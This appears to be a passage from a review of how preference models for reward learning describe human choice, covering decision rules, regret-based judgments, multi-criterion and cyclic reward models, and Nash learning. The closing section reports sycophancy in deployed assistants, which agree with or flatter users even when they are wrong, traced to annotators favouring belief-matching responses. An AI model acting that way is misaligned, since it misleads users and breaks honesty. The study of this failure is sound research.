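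Differences in rules can also be mistaken for differences in tastes. Without the two rules, the model could fit drivers who never traded time against money only by assigning them extreme tastes, and the estimated standard deviation was 268 kroner an hour (about £32). With the rules, it was 126 kroner (about £15). Hess and colleagues conclude that some apparent variation in tastes may be variation in rules. However, the lower figure covers only the drivers the model treats as trading time against money, so part of the drop comes from leaving out the most extreme people.

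A driver who picks the cheaper trip every time may be following a rule or trading time against money, and which explanation is more likely depends on what tastes the researcher thinks possible. Suppose 7% of drivers always choose the cheaper trip by rule, 90% trade time against money, and one driver picks the cheaper trip in all eight choices. If drivers who trade would pick it 70% of the time, the chance that one of them picks it eight times in a row is about 6%, and this driver is more likely than not (57%) to be following the rule. If they strongly dislike spending and would pick it 90% of the time, that chance rises to 43%, and the probability that this driver is following the rule falls to 15%.

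This survey was also unusually well suited to finding rules because it had only two criteria and no ties. Hess and colleagues point out that with more criteria, many different rules can explain the same choices. If an annotator always picks the longer answer, or a driver always picks the cheaper trip, the choices alone may not show which rule produced them.

### Switching from one choice to the next

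Swait and Adamowicz (1997), in *Choice Task Complexity and Decision Strategy Selection*, allow for the same person changing strategy between choices. They used a survey in which 280 people made a total of 3,942 choices among frozen orange juices that differed in brand, grade, sweetness, package size and price. Each person faced up to 16 choices, each with three or four options.

In Swait and Adamowicz's model, a person is in one of several hidden states at each choice, and each state has its own weights. The chance of being in a state depends on how hard the current choice is and how much difficulty the person has already faced. They measured difficulty by entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is a rough estimate of each option's chance of being chosen. Entropy is 0.69 for two equally attractive options and 0.33 for a choice that splits 90 to 10. To estimate p without knowing people's preferences,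 they gave every attribute equal weight. They added up the entropies of earlier choices to measure accumulated effort.

A model with three states fitted best, scoring 7,290 on a measure that penalises extra parameters (lower is better), compared with 7,473 for one state and 7,302 for four. In one state, people used many attributes across all the brands. In another, they relied mostly on brand and sweetness. In the third, they used only a few features, mainly those of the generic juice. People became more likely to be in the brand-and-sweetness state as choices got harder and effort accumulated.

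This evidence that people simplify as they get tired or the options get closer comes from choices alone, without tracking what people looked at. Tiredness and closeness are two of the triggers that an ordinary reward model can't take into account.

The evidence that people changed rules, rather than just weights, is weaker. Every state in the model is a weighted sum, and Swait and Adamowicz (2001), in *The Influence of Task Complexity on Consumer Choice*, describe strategy selection "within a maintained compensatory framework". When an attribute's weight was not statistically significant, they infer that people ignored the attribute, but the weight may be real but poorly estimated.

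The model also assumes that everyone in a state has the same tastes, and the fitting treats one person's choices as if they came from different people. Some of the apparent differences between states could therefore be differences between juice drinkers. But stable differences between people wouldn't easily explain why some states became more common and others less common during the survey, since everyone made a similar series of choices.

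### How many rules to allow

A model with enough rules can fit almost any set of choices, so a better fit doesn't show that a person used all of them. In 2013 the psychologists Benjamin Scheibehenne, Jörg Rieskamp and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers proposed a Bayesian way to test such models, called toolbox models because they assume a person draws on a set of strategies. The method compares the probability each model gave the choices before being fitted to them. This penalizes a flexible toolbox, because it spreads its predictions over more possible patterns of choices.

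Suppose a person makes 10 choices between pairs on which take-the-best and tallying disagree, and slips one time in ten. Under the single-rule model, they always use take-the-best. Under the toolbox model, they pick between the two rules each time, and every probability of picking take-the-best is equally plausible in advance. If nine of the 10 choices fit take-the-best, that result is about five times as probable under the single-rule model as under the toolbox model. If only six fit, the result is about 10 times as probable under the toolbox model.

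The comparison covers only the models a researcher includes. Someone who adds up weighted criteria and often finds the options nearly equal could also produce six choices out of 10. A researcher who left out that model would find good evidence for a toolbox that the person never used.

### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

A preference model can also be wrong about what people are scoring. This matters most when they compare sequences of actions, such as two clips of a robot or a car. Models usually assume that people prefer the clip with the higher *partial return*, the sum of the rewards within it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which this seems wrong. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, a car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first has the higher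 partial return because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would probably prefer the second.

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by *regret*, meaning how far the actions fall short of the best possible ones. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

regret = V(start) − [rewards in the clip + V(end)]

where V is the most reward anyone could still collect from that position. The chance of preferring one clip is then a logistic function of the difference in regret, with lower regret better.

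*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) illustrates the difference between the partial-return and regret models with two clips that each have a partial return of −2, in a task where each step gives a reward of −1. Suppose both clips start five steps from the goal. Moving two steps towards it leaves three, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. Moving two steps away leaves seven, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The partial-return model predicts that people are indifferent between the clips, while the regret model predicts that they choose the one that approaches the goal 98% of the time.

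To test the two models, Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game in which a van earned or lost money for events such as reaching its destination or hitting a sheep. The 50 people who passed a comprehension check gave 1,812 preferences between pairs of paths. The average loss was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for the partial-return model, against 0.69 for guessing. This means the models assigned probabilities of about 57% and 54% to people's actual choices, so the regret model predicted better but left most of the variation unexplained. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the path that ended in a better position, which the partial-return model can't explain.

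People's choices can also reveal more when they judge by regret than when they judge by outcomes. Suppose a gamble pays 11 or −10 with equal chances, and refusing it pays nothing. Taking the gamble is better on average than refusing it, but would be worse if the prize were 9. Someone who judges only by outcomes and makes no errors prefers winning to refusing and refusing to losing in both cases, so their choices don't show whether the gamble is worth taking. Someone who judges by regret prefers taking the gamble when the prize is 11 and refusing it when the prize is 9, whether the gamble wins or loses. Knox and colleagues prove that with unlimited data from people who follow the regret model, a learner can always work out which behaviour is best.

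With all the human data, both models learned rewards that led to near-optimal driving. The regret model did so more often when the data were scarce. However, it is more demanding for people because they have to recognise good decisions, which is hard in an unfamiliar task.

The regret model still gives each clip one number, but the number measures something different, so a learner should infer something different from it. For most language-model training, in which people compare single responses, the two models are effectively equivalent. The difference could matter for an AI agent that works through many steps, because an annotator might rate an unfinished attempt lower for heading in the wrong direction, even if nothing has failed yet.

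### Training people to fit the model

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people conform to a given preference model rather than find one that described them better. They used the delivery game again and randomly assigned participants to a control group or to a group steered towards partial return or regret.

In the first experiment, the researchers showed people each path's partial return or regret without telling them to use it. This isn't possible in real annotation, where nobody knows the true reward, but it shows how easily people can be influenced. In the second, the researchers taught people to calculate one of the two quantities, gave them practice pairs with feedback, and told them to choose by that quantity. In a follow-up, they taught people the rule in the delivery game and then tested them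 in a new game about a spaceship. The lightest intervention only changed the question from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

| Intervention | People per group | Towards partial return | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity | 39 to 43 | Clear shift | Clear shift |
| Training, same game | 10 | Clear shift | Clear shift |
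| Training, new game | 10 | Clear shift | No shift |
| Changing the question | 9 | Small shift | No significant shift |

The rewards learned from the steered choices usually led to better driving than those learned from the control group's choices. The exception was when people were trained towards partial return in the same game. Their choices fitted the model better, but the learned rewards performed worse, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute to the limits on what can be learned from partial return. So making annotators' choices fit the assumed model better doesn't guarantee a better reward.

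Tiredness may explain why training people to choose by regret didn't carry over to the new game. People in that group found it harder to focus than those trained on partial return (2.4 against 1.2 on a seven-point scale of difficulty) and felt less able to work out the quantity they were taught. They also had less room to change, since people in the control group already chose largely by regret.

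Changing the question can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with random outcomes, the researchers asked 10 people "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping they would consider both the rewards so far and the final position. Their choices did not shift significantly towards that way of judging, but they did shift significantly towards regret.

Most of these groups were small, and the statistical tests compared individual choices. One person's 50 choices are not independent, so the results for groups of nine or ten people are less certain than the significance levels imply. The large effects of displaying the quantity are more certain because those groups had about 40 people each.

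Participants in these experiments were told what the van's goals were worth, so steering could change how they turned those values into choices without changing the values. An annotator judging a poem is given no such values, and training them to count only certain qualities could make their judgments leave out something they care about. Even in the game, people trained on partial return learned to apply a rule that they often thought picked the wrong path. When asked how often they agreed with the rule, they gave an average of only 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for those trained on regret.

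## Preference models for language models that use more than one score

Developers can change the preference model instead of training people to fit it. Some reward models score each criterion separately, others hold several complete rankings, and others compare two responses without scoring either one individually. These designs are still exceptions. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (October 2026) describes reward modelling as learning one Bradley-Terry score per response.

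### A score for each criterion

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built a reward model called ArmoRM. It predicts a response's ratings on 19 criteria, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity (wordiness). A small second network reads the prompt and gives each criterion a weight. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. The final score of response y to prompt x is

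R(x, y) = Σ_i g_i(x) r_i(x, y)

where r_i is the score on criterion i and g_i is its weight.

Suppose one answer gets 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, and another gets 0.5 and 0.9. On a maths question, with weights of 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, the first answer scores 0.83 and the second 0.54. On a question about poisons, with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, they score 0.34 and 0.82.

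The weights depend on the prompt but not on the other response, so for any one prompt ArmoRM computes a weighted sum with fixed weights. Each response still gets a single score, so the model can't represent cyclic preferences. An ordinary reward model also takes the prompt as input and could in principle learn the same final scores.

Separate scores also let a developer see whether a high total came from helpfulness or from length, and correct it. Wang and colleagues found that most of their criterion scores rose with verbosity, so they subtracted just enough of the verbosity score from each to remove the correlation. This was a decision about what should count rather than a finding about what people want, but in the PRISM data more participants asked for longer answers than for shorter ones.

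Converting ratings into choices also discards how far apart the ratings were. A pair of responses rated 5 and 1 gets the same label as a pair rated 3 and 2.

Wang and colleagues tested ArmoRM on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs in which one response is labelled as better. The table shows the percentage of pairs each model ranked correctly. They built ArmoRM on the Bradley-Terry model in the first row.

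| Model | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Older test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 83.6 | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 74.9 |
| ArmoRM | 89.0 | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 74.3 |

The overall gain of 5.4 points can't be credited to the separate scores alone, because ArmoRM also used more data. Wang and colleagues froze the Bradley-Terry network, fitted a new last layer to about 585,000 rated examples, and then trained the weighting network on about a million pairs. These included 80,000 pairs from a dataset on checking the steps of mathematical solutions, which may explain part of the large gain in reasoning. Most of the ratings also did not clearly come from people. About 200 people in the United States rated the 35,000 examples from the HelpSteer dataset, but GPT-4 rated the 240,000 from UltraFeedback.

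### How separate the criteria are

Several scores add little information if they all rise and fall together. *HelpSteer* (2023) asked annotators to rate each response from one to five on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The correlation between correctness and helpfulness was 0.85 in that dataset and 0.94 in its successor, *HelpSteer2* (2024), where one rating accounts for about 89% of the variation in the other.

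The instructions probably cause some of this overlap, because they define a correct response as one with no mistakes that also covers everything the prompt asked for. People may also form an overall impression first and let it influence each rating, as Hosking and colleagues suspected of their crowdworkers. Verbosity was much more distinct. Its correlation with helpfulness fell from 0.26 to 0.06, which *HelpSteer2* takes as a sign that wordiness influenced the annotators less.

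### Other ways of setting and combining the weights

Later models differ mainly in where the weights come from. *Learning What Matters* (2026), on reward models for images and text, first predicts which criteria are relevant to the prompt and then computes an overall reward. *VRM* (2026) treats the weights as a hidden variable and infers them from the prompt. To train this step, it gives a criterion more weight when the preferred response has a high rating on it. But a high rating is a doubtful guide to how someone chose. If two answers are both harmless and the annotator picks the more helpful one, the chosen answer has a high rating for harmlessness even though harmlessness did not affect the choice.

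Users can also set the weights themselves. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), each prompt begins with an instruction to give, for example, 70% of the weight to one objective and 30% to another, and training rewards the language model for the weighted sum of the two. One language model can then serve people with different trade-offs without retraining. But users have to know their weights, and the participants in the kidney interviews couldn't state theirs precisely.

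*MINT* (2026) replaces the weighted sum with a minimum, so each response receives the lower of its scores on two criteria. A response with scores of 9 and 3 gets 3 and loses to one with scores of 6 and 5, which gets 5. A weighted sum with equal weights would rank the first response higher. The minimum is non-compensatory, but it still produces one number per response. An AI judge provides all the ratings, under instructions not to let one criterion influence the other.

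Training a single score alongside criterion scores can improve the criterion scores. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) trains both on the same network. In its case study, a model trained only on HelpSteer2's criteria was biased by style, and adding the single score reduced this bias.

### Several rankings in one model

A weighted sum doesn't describe an annotator who judges one pair by accuracy and the next by brevity. A mixture model gives each ranking its own set of scores and assumes that each choice came from one of the rankings. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, use this formula for the chance of choosing item i over item j:

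P(i over j) = Σ_k π_k [α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) σ(θ_ik − θ_jk)]

Here θ_ik is the score of item i in ranking k, σ is the logistic curve from the Bradley-Terry model, and π_k is the share of choices that come from ranking k. The term α_k is the share of those choices that are effectively coin flips. With one ranking and no coin flips, the model reduces to Bradley-Terry.

The formula can reproduce all three win rates of the earlier annotator, who used one rule 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, and made mistakes in 10% of comparisons. It does so when the gaps between scores are large and α is 0.2, because the better item in each ranking then wins 90% of the time. A single Bradley-Terry score couldn't reproduce all three rates. Without the coin-flip term, a mixture might need an extra ranking to fit the mistakes of an annotator who follows a single rule.

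Chawla and colleagues had seven language models, rather than people, compare every pair from sets of 50 items. The models chose which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which US city had more people, or which isotope had the longer half-life. The researchers varied the wording and the order of the two items. In nearly every case, the choices violated strong stochastic transitivity by more than chance could explain, and the violations remained when the wording and order were fixed. A single score with independent noise therefore can't account for these violations.

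Chawla and colleagues checked for overfitting by holding out all the comparisons for a fifth of the pairs at a time. In most cases, a mixture of up to five rankings predicted the held-out choices at least as well as the Bradley-Terry model. The gains were largest for the car dilemmas and the half-lives.

The half-life results are hard to explain if the rankings represent values or decision rules, because those questions have right answers. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings, which together produced 41% of its choices, but 41st in its main ranking. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion. A mixture can therefore fit better because the chooser makes consistent mistakes about particular items.

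The mixture was also fitted to human answers from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a driverless car should spare. The largest component, with 59% of the choices, protected children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, protected doctors, executives and other law-abiding people of high status. The remaining 15% had no clear interpretation. Because the data pool many people and the formula picks a new ranking for each comparison, the fit can't show whether 59% of people held the first view or individuals moved between views.

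Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish several rankings from correlated noise, such as an error that affects all the pregnant characters at once. They also haven't checked the rankings against other evidence, such as the models' written reasoning. The method recovered up to four rankings well in simulations, but they generated the simulated data from the same formula the method uses.

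A developer who has fitted a mixture still has to decide how to train with it. They can pick one ranking, let each user choose, or average the scores back into a single score.

### A vector for each response

To represent a cycle, a model has to take account of both responses. The obvious way is to feed them into the network together, but ranking 64 responses then means processing 2,016 pairs. The General Preference Model (GPM) avoids this cost. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, process each response once and give it a vector, which is a list of numbers, instead of a score. A simple formula then compares any two vectors. If A has the vector (a_1, a_2) and B has (b_1, b_2), the preference for A over B is

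s(A over B) = a_1 b_2 − a_2 b_1

and the chance of choosing A is 1 / (1 + e^−s). Swapping A and B reverses the sign of s, a property called skew-symmetry, so the two chances always add up to 1.

Two numbers per response are enough to store a cycle. Let A be (1, 0), B be (0, 1) and C be (−1, −1):

| Comparison | Calculation | s | Chance of choosing the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 × 1 − 0 × 0 | 1 | 73% |
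| B over C | 0 × (−1) − 1 × (−1) | 1 | 73% |
| C over A | (−1) × 0 − (−1) × 1 | 1 | 73% |

The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which every vector has the form (r, 1), so the formula gives r_A − r_B, the difference between the two scores. For longer vectors, GPM applies the formula to successive pairs of numbers and adds the results. Zhang and colleagues prove that vectors with 2k numbers can represent any pattern of preferences among k responses.

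They tested this on four small datasets of cyclic preferences, where GPM predicted 100% of the choices correctly and the Bradley-Terry model between 50% and 63%. They compare the Bradley-Terry results to random guessing, but that model could have scored at most 67%, because no ranking can get more than two of the three choices in a cycle right.

Zhang and colleagues constructed the cycles artificially from UltraFeedback's ratings, by looking for three responses that formed a cycle if the criterion changed between comparisons. For example, A might beat B on honesty, B beat C on helpfulness, and C beat A on truthfulness. No person or AI judge had made these cyclic choices. The result shows that GPM can represent a cycle, which the algebra already guarantees, and that a network can learn one, but it is not evidence that annotators produce cycles.

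### Separating the ranking from the cycle

With only two numbers per response, GPM can't represent a response that beats every member of a cycle. In the example above, the vectors of A, B and C add up to zero. The preference scores of any fourth response against these three therefore also add up to zero, so it can't beat all of them. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that longer vectors solve the problem for some cycles, but that vectors of any fixed length fail for others.

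Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC) therefore gives each response both a score and a vector:

s(A over B) = (r_A − r_B) + (the GPM formula applied to the vectors of A and B)

The design is based on a theorem that any pattern of preference strengths can be split into a transitive part, which comes from differences between scores, and a cyclic part, which averages out to zero. In this design the cyclic part is bounded, so a response with a high enough score can beat every member of a cycle.

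A cyclic part can appear even when nobody's preferences form a cycle, as with the annotator who follows one accuracy-first rule and slips one time in ten, or the annotator who switches between two rules. For a set of three responses, the size of the cyclic part is the sum of the log-odds around the loop from X to Y to Z and back to X, divided by three. Log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, which is 2.20 for a 90% win rate and 0.66 for a 66% win rate.

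| | One rule | Two rules |
|---|---|---|
| X beats Y | 90% | 90% |
| Y beats Z | 90% | 66% |
| X beats Z | 90% | 66% |
| Sum around the loop | 2.20 + 2.20 − 2.20 | 2.20 + 0.66 − 0.66 |
| Cyclic part | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Both annotators prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and X to Z, yet both have a cyclic part of the same size. The cyclic part measures departure from the Bradley-Terry formula, so it doesn't show whether an annotator switches rules.

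HRC doesn't separate the two parts cleanly in practice either. The theory requires the vectors to average zero, but in one trained model they averaged about (0.13, −0.51). Huang and colleagues accept that the vector part may have captured some of the ranking.

### Accuracy against Bradley-Terry

Huang and colleagues retrained all three models from scratch. Both groups used collections of about 80,000 preference pairs and the same two base networks, Gemma with 2 billion parameters and Llama with 8 billion. The table gives the scores of the best version of each model, in percent. RewardBench 2 is a harder successor to RewardBench in which the model must pick the best of four responses.

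| Test and base network | Bradley-Terry | GPM | HRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Gemma (Zhang and colleagues) | 74.9 | 82.3 | – |
| RewardBench, Gemma (Huang and colleagues) | 79.8 | 81.0 | 82.2 |
| RewardBench, Llama (Zhang and colleagues) | 90.6 | 91.9 | – |
| RewardBench, Llama (Huang and colleagues) | 90.5 | 91.1 | 92.0 |
| RewardBench 2, Gemma (Huang and colleagues) | 55.9 | 56.4 | 57.6 |
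| RewardBench 2, Llama (Huang and colleagues) | 70.1 | 70.1 | 71.0 |

GPM's 7.4-point lead with the smaller network shrank to 1.2 points in the second study, mostly because the retrained Bradley-Terry model scored five points higher. A gain that depends this much on the baseline's training is weak evidence about preferences. HRC's leads are more consistent but small. Both GPM and HRC also benefit from having their best vector length chosen on the benchmark itself.

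Details unrelated to cycles mattered about as much. In one version of HRC on Llama, dropping the requirement that every vector have length 1 raised the RewardBench 2 score from 70.7 to 71.3. Huang and colleagues also cite HRC's lead over both rivals on questions with several equally good answers as evidence that it handles complex preferences. With Llama, that lead was 74.5% to 73.5%, or one question out of 102.

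### Training without a score to maximise

If preferences form a cycle, there is no best response to train towards. Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces the goal of a high score. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) defines the new goal as a language model whose responses win, on average, at least half their comparisons against those of any other model. In game theory, a pair of such models is a Nash equilibrium, because neither could do better by changing its responses.

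Suppose people prefer A to B 90% of the time, B to C 60% of the time, and C to A 60% of the time. If each pair is compared equally often, A wins 65% of its comparisons, C 50% and B 35%, so Bradley-Terry training ranks A first. A language model trained only to get the highest score would always write A, even though people prefer C to A 60% of the time. At the Nash equilibrium, the language model writes C two thirds of the time and A and B one sixth of the time each, and no response beats this mixture more than half the time.

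It is less clear whether users are better off. One time in six, the equilibrium gives them B, although 90% of them would prefer A. The guarantee is about winning comparisons, not about how much anyone benefits. If one response beats every other, the equilibrium is to write that response every time, so Nash learning helps mainly when there is no such winner, or when Bradley-Terry training fails to rank the winner first.

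In practice, the language model plays against itself. In each of three training rounds in Huang and colleagues' experiments, it wrote five responses to each prompt, and the preference model estimated how often each would beat the others. Training then raised the probability of responses that did better than average. Each response still has a number in every round, but it is the response's win rate against the language model's current answers, so it changes as they do. In the example above, if A, B and C are equally common at first, A has the highest win rate and becomes more common. Once A makes up 80% of the answers and the other two 10% each, C wins 57% of the time and A only 53%, so training starts to favour C.

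The convergence theorem applies to the average of the language models from all the rounds, and the gap shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds. Three rounds may therefore leave the final model far from the equilibrium.

Most evaluations of the resulting language models have used AI judges. Zhang and colleagues trained a language model with self-play and had GPT-4-Turbo compare its answers with a reference model's. After three rounds with the smaller preference models, training with GPM gave a win rate of 45.6%, against 42.1% with Bradley-Terry. But the model trained with GPM also gave longer answers, averaging 2,498 tokens against 2,136. After a correction for length, its win rate was lower, at 36.1% against 40.0%.

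Huang and colleagues did better on the length-corrected measure, where their full method scored 44.8% and Bradley-Terry 40.1%. With preference models built on Llama, the lead was only 41.9% to 40.6%. Their method also changes the weights of HRC's two parts over time. The schedule that worked best gave the cyclic part no weight in the first round, about 0.29 in the second and 0.42 in the third, and gave the transitive part more than its normal weight throughout. This makes it hard to attribute the gain mainly to modelling cycles, although HRC with constant weights also beat Bradley-Terry in the first comparison, with 43.0%.

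### Cycles in AI judges

AI judges supply many of the labels for these models, and their preferences sometimes form cycles. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two judges compare three language models' answers to the same instructions. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive for 4.0% of instructions when the three models differed clearly in quality, and for 8.5% when they were similar. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 21% to 23% in every case, close to the 25% that random choices would give. Xu and colleagues suspect that this judge couldn't distinguish better answers from worse ones.

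Part of the problem is position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. Some cycles remained after Xu and colleagues averaged the judgments over both orders of the answers. But when they averaged over all the instructions and ranked 20 language models, they found no cycles.

A reward model trained on an AI judge's choices may gain accuracy by learning the judge's inconsistencies. Wang, Zhang and Huang's groups did not train the same pair of models once on human choices and once on an AI judge's, so we can't tell from their results how much of each gain would remain with human labels alone.

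### Why better accuracy doesn't show that annotators switch

A more complicated preference model can predict new choices better for reasons unrelated to how people decide. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, kept a single Bradley-Terry score but gave the reward model four extra inputs: the response's length, its toxicity, its similarity to the prompt and whether it was a refusal. On the Anthropic dataset, accuracy rose from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This gain with a single score is at least as impressive as those from vectors and mixtures.

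Comparing two responses directly can also help when preferences contain no cycles. In *Omni-Reward* (2025), the small model Gemma-3-4B picked the right response 66.6% of the time when it saw both, but only 37.6% of the time when it scored them separately. Seeing both may make the differences easier to notice, and separate scores on a coarse scale often tie.

Being able to represent cycles gives a model no advantage on RewardBench, however common cycles are in people's preferences. Each question has one chosen and one rejected response, so the labels contain no cycles and a model with a single score could answer every question correctly. GPM's lead on this test must come from learning more from the training data, perhaps because of its extra parameters or its limits on the size of the vectors.

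Accuracy can also fail to reveal switching that does occur. For the annotator with two rules, the best possible model predicts X over Y, Y over Z and X over Z, and is right in 74% of comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model ranks the responses in the same order, so it is right equally often. The models differ only in their predicted probabilities, with an average loss of 0.58 for Bradley-Terry and 0.54 for a model that predicts the true rates. The same kind of difference appears for the one-rule annotator who slips one time in ten, so even a lower loss wouldn't show that an annotator had switched rules.

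## Simulated learners and deployed products

A wrong account of human choice matters in practice if it changes what a trained system does. Researchers can show this directly in simulations, where they set the true reward and can compare it with the one a learner infers. In deployed products, nobody knows the true reward, so the evidence comes from failures people noticed and companies' explanations of them.

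### Two losses for one rating

In *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings*, Wu, White and colleagues (2025) start from the claim that people combine several strategies when they make decisions. Someone rating a clip of a robot might sort it into a category, such as good or bad, and also judge how far it falls from some internal standard. Sorting resembles classification in machine learning, and judging a distance resembles regression, which predicts a quantity.

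Their method trains one reward model on both tasks. The model gives each step of a clip a reward and adds these up. For classification, it divides the range of possible totals into intervals, one per rating, and computes the probability that the clip belongs in each. An earlier method, rating-based reinforcement learning, uses only this part. For regression, the new method converts each rating into a target number and penalises the squared difference between that number and the clip's total. The full loss is

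L = L_cls / (2λ_cls²) + log λ_cls + L_reg / (2λ_reg²) + log λ_reg

L_cls and L_reg are the classification and regression losses. Training adjusts λ_cls and λ_reg along with the reward model. A larger λ reduces the weight on its loss, and the log terms stop both λs from growing without limit.

For given losses, the best value of each λ² equals the corresponding loss. If the classification loss is 1 and the regression loss is 0.25, the weights are 0.5 and 2. These weights measure how well the reward model currently fits each target, not how much a person relied on each way of judging. They also depend on units, since making the regression targets and predictions ten times larger would make the regression weight 100 times smaller. Because one pair of weights covers the whole dataset, the method can't represent a person who sorts one clip into a category and measures the next against a standard.

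Wu and colleagues added regression because, they argue, the classification loss ignores the order of the ratings and so penalizes mistaking a 3 for a 4 as much as mistaking it for a 1. This is true of many classifiers, but not of their formula, because its intervals lie in order along one scale. Suppose four ratings split a scale from 0 to 1 into equal intervals, and the reward model places a clip at 0.6, in the third interval. With the paper's settings, the loss is 2.5 if the true rating was the highest and 7.0 if it was the lowest.

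The experiments used six simulated control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, catching a ball in a cup, spinning an object with a finger, and moving a two-legged walker, a "half cheetah" and a four-legged robot. For each task, the researchers tried rating scales with two to six levels. Each setting used 2,000 ratings from early in training and ten runs of four million steps.

The combined method consistently outperformed the earlier rating method. It usually beat versions that used only one of the losses or weighted them equally, though one of these simpler versions sometimes did slightly better on the pole and walker tasks. With a suitable number of ratings, it also beat a standard algorithm trained on the task's true reward. The ratings came from that reward and can't contain more information about the task, so the learned reward was probably easier to learn from. Choosing the best number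 of ratings after seeing the results also favours the method.

Wu and colleagues simulated the ratings in these experiments by setting boundaries on the true reward by hand, so the rater always followed one rule. The gains therefore can't come from capturing a mixture of strategies. Using two training losses isn't evidence of two human strategies either, and the output is still a single reward. A test of whether the method handles a mixture would need simulated or human raters who are known to switch strategies, and would check whether the method recovers what they want better than one that assumes a single rule.

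### How errors in the human model reach the reward

A learner with a slightly wrong model of people might infer a slightly wrong reward or a completely wrong one. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies this problem for learners that infer rewards from people's actions, not from their comparisons of responses. The learner models people as noisily rational, meaning that they are more likely to take better actions, and picks the reward that best explains what they did. The paper measures the error in the human model by its KL divergence from the person's real behaviour, which is zero when the two are identical, and the error in the reward by the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters.

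Hong and colleagues' worst-case theorem covers tasks with continuous actions, such as how far to press a pedal. For any limit on the divergence, however small, there is a possible person who stays within it in every situation but whose reward the learner infers with a squared error more than half the largest possible. The proof gives this person a narrow habit, like that of a driver who wants to go slowly but tends to press the pedal to almost exactly 73.1% of its range. No other single position is more likely, but the habit can cover such a narrow range that the driver almost never acts on it, which keeps the divergence small. A learner whose data happened to contain only that position would conclude that the driver wants to go fast. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the habit has to match the data exactly.

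They also prove a more reassuring result, under a condition called strong log-concavity:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence

The constant c is larger when behaviour responds more sharply to the reward. If c is 0.5 and the average divergence is 0.01, the expected squared error is at most 0.04, and halving the divergence halves this limit. Roughly, the condition means that once raising a reward makes an action less likely, raising it further never makes the action more likely.

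Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task that violates the log-concavity condition, and some ordinary annotators would violate it too. For example, an annotator might follow one set of scores but flip a coin in a fifth of comparisons. They would then pick any response at least 10% of the time, however bad it is. Log-concavity rules out such a minimum, so the bound doesn't cover this annotator. The inferred reward may still be close to correct, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

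In the experiments, small errors in the human model led to small errors in the inferred reward. Some simulated people in grid mazes underestimated how often they would slip in the wrong direction, and others cared too little about later rewards. In Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad, simulated players misjudged the engines or were still learning. Ten real people also played and tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a model to imitate the pooled play of these ten people. They then had the learner infer the landing pad's position under a series of assumptions about how people play, from near-perfect play to this imitation. The inferred position became more accurate as the assumption approached the imitation.

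This was a fairly easy test. The reward had one unknown number, and pooling the players averaged out their differences and any changes of approach within a game. The assumed model also moved straight towards the right answer. A developer who replaces the Bradley-Terry model with a different wrong model can't be sure that the new one will do the same.

Simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021) suggest that a wrong assumption about how a person chooses can harm reward learning more than the person's irrationality does. In one example, a person who looks only a few steps ahead goes to a nearby reward without seeing another one further away. A learner that assumes the person saw both infers that the distant reward can't be much better, while a learner that accounts for the short-sightedness doesn't. Similarly, Bradley-Terry training treats an annotator's choice as a judgment of the whole text,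 even if the annotator stopped reading a long answer before the end.

### Agreement with the user in preference data

The best-known failure of this kind in real products is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with users or flatter them even when they are wrong. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. They then looked for a cause in the helpfulness half of the Anthropic dataset.

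GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. A weighted sum of these features predicted 71.3% of the human choices held out for testing, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. With everything else equal, a single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by at most about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Annotators also chose truthful responses more often.

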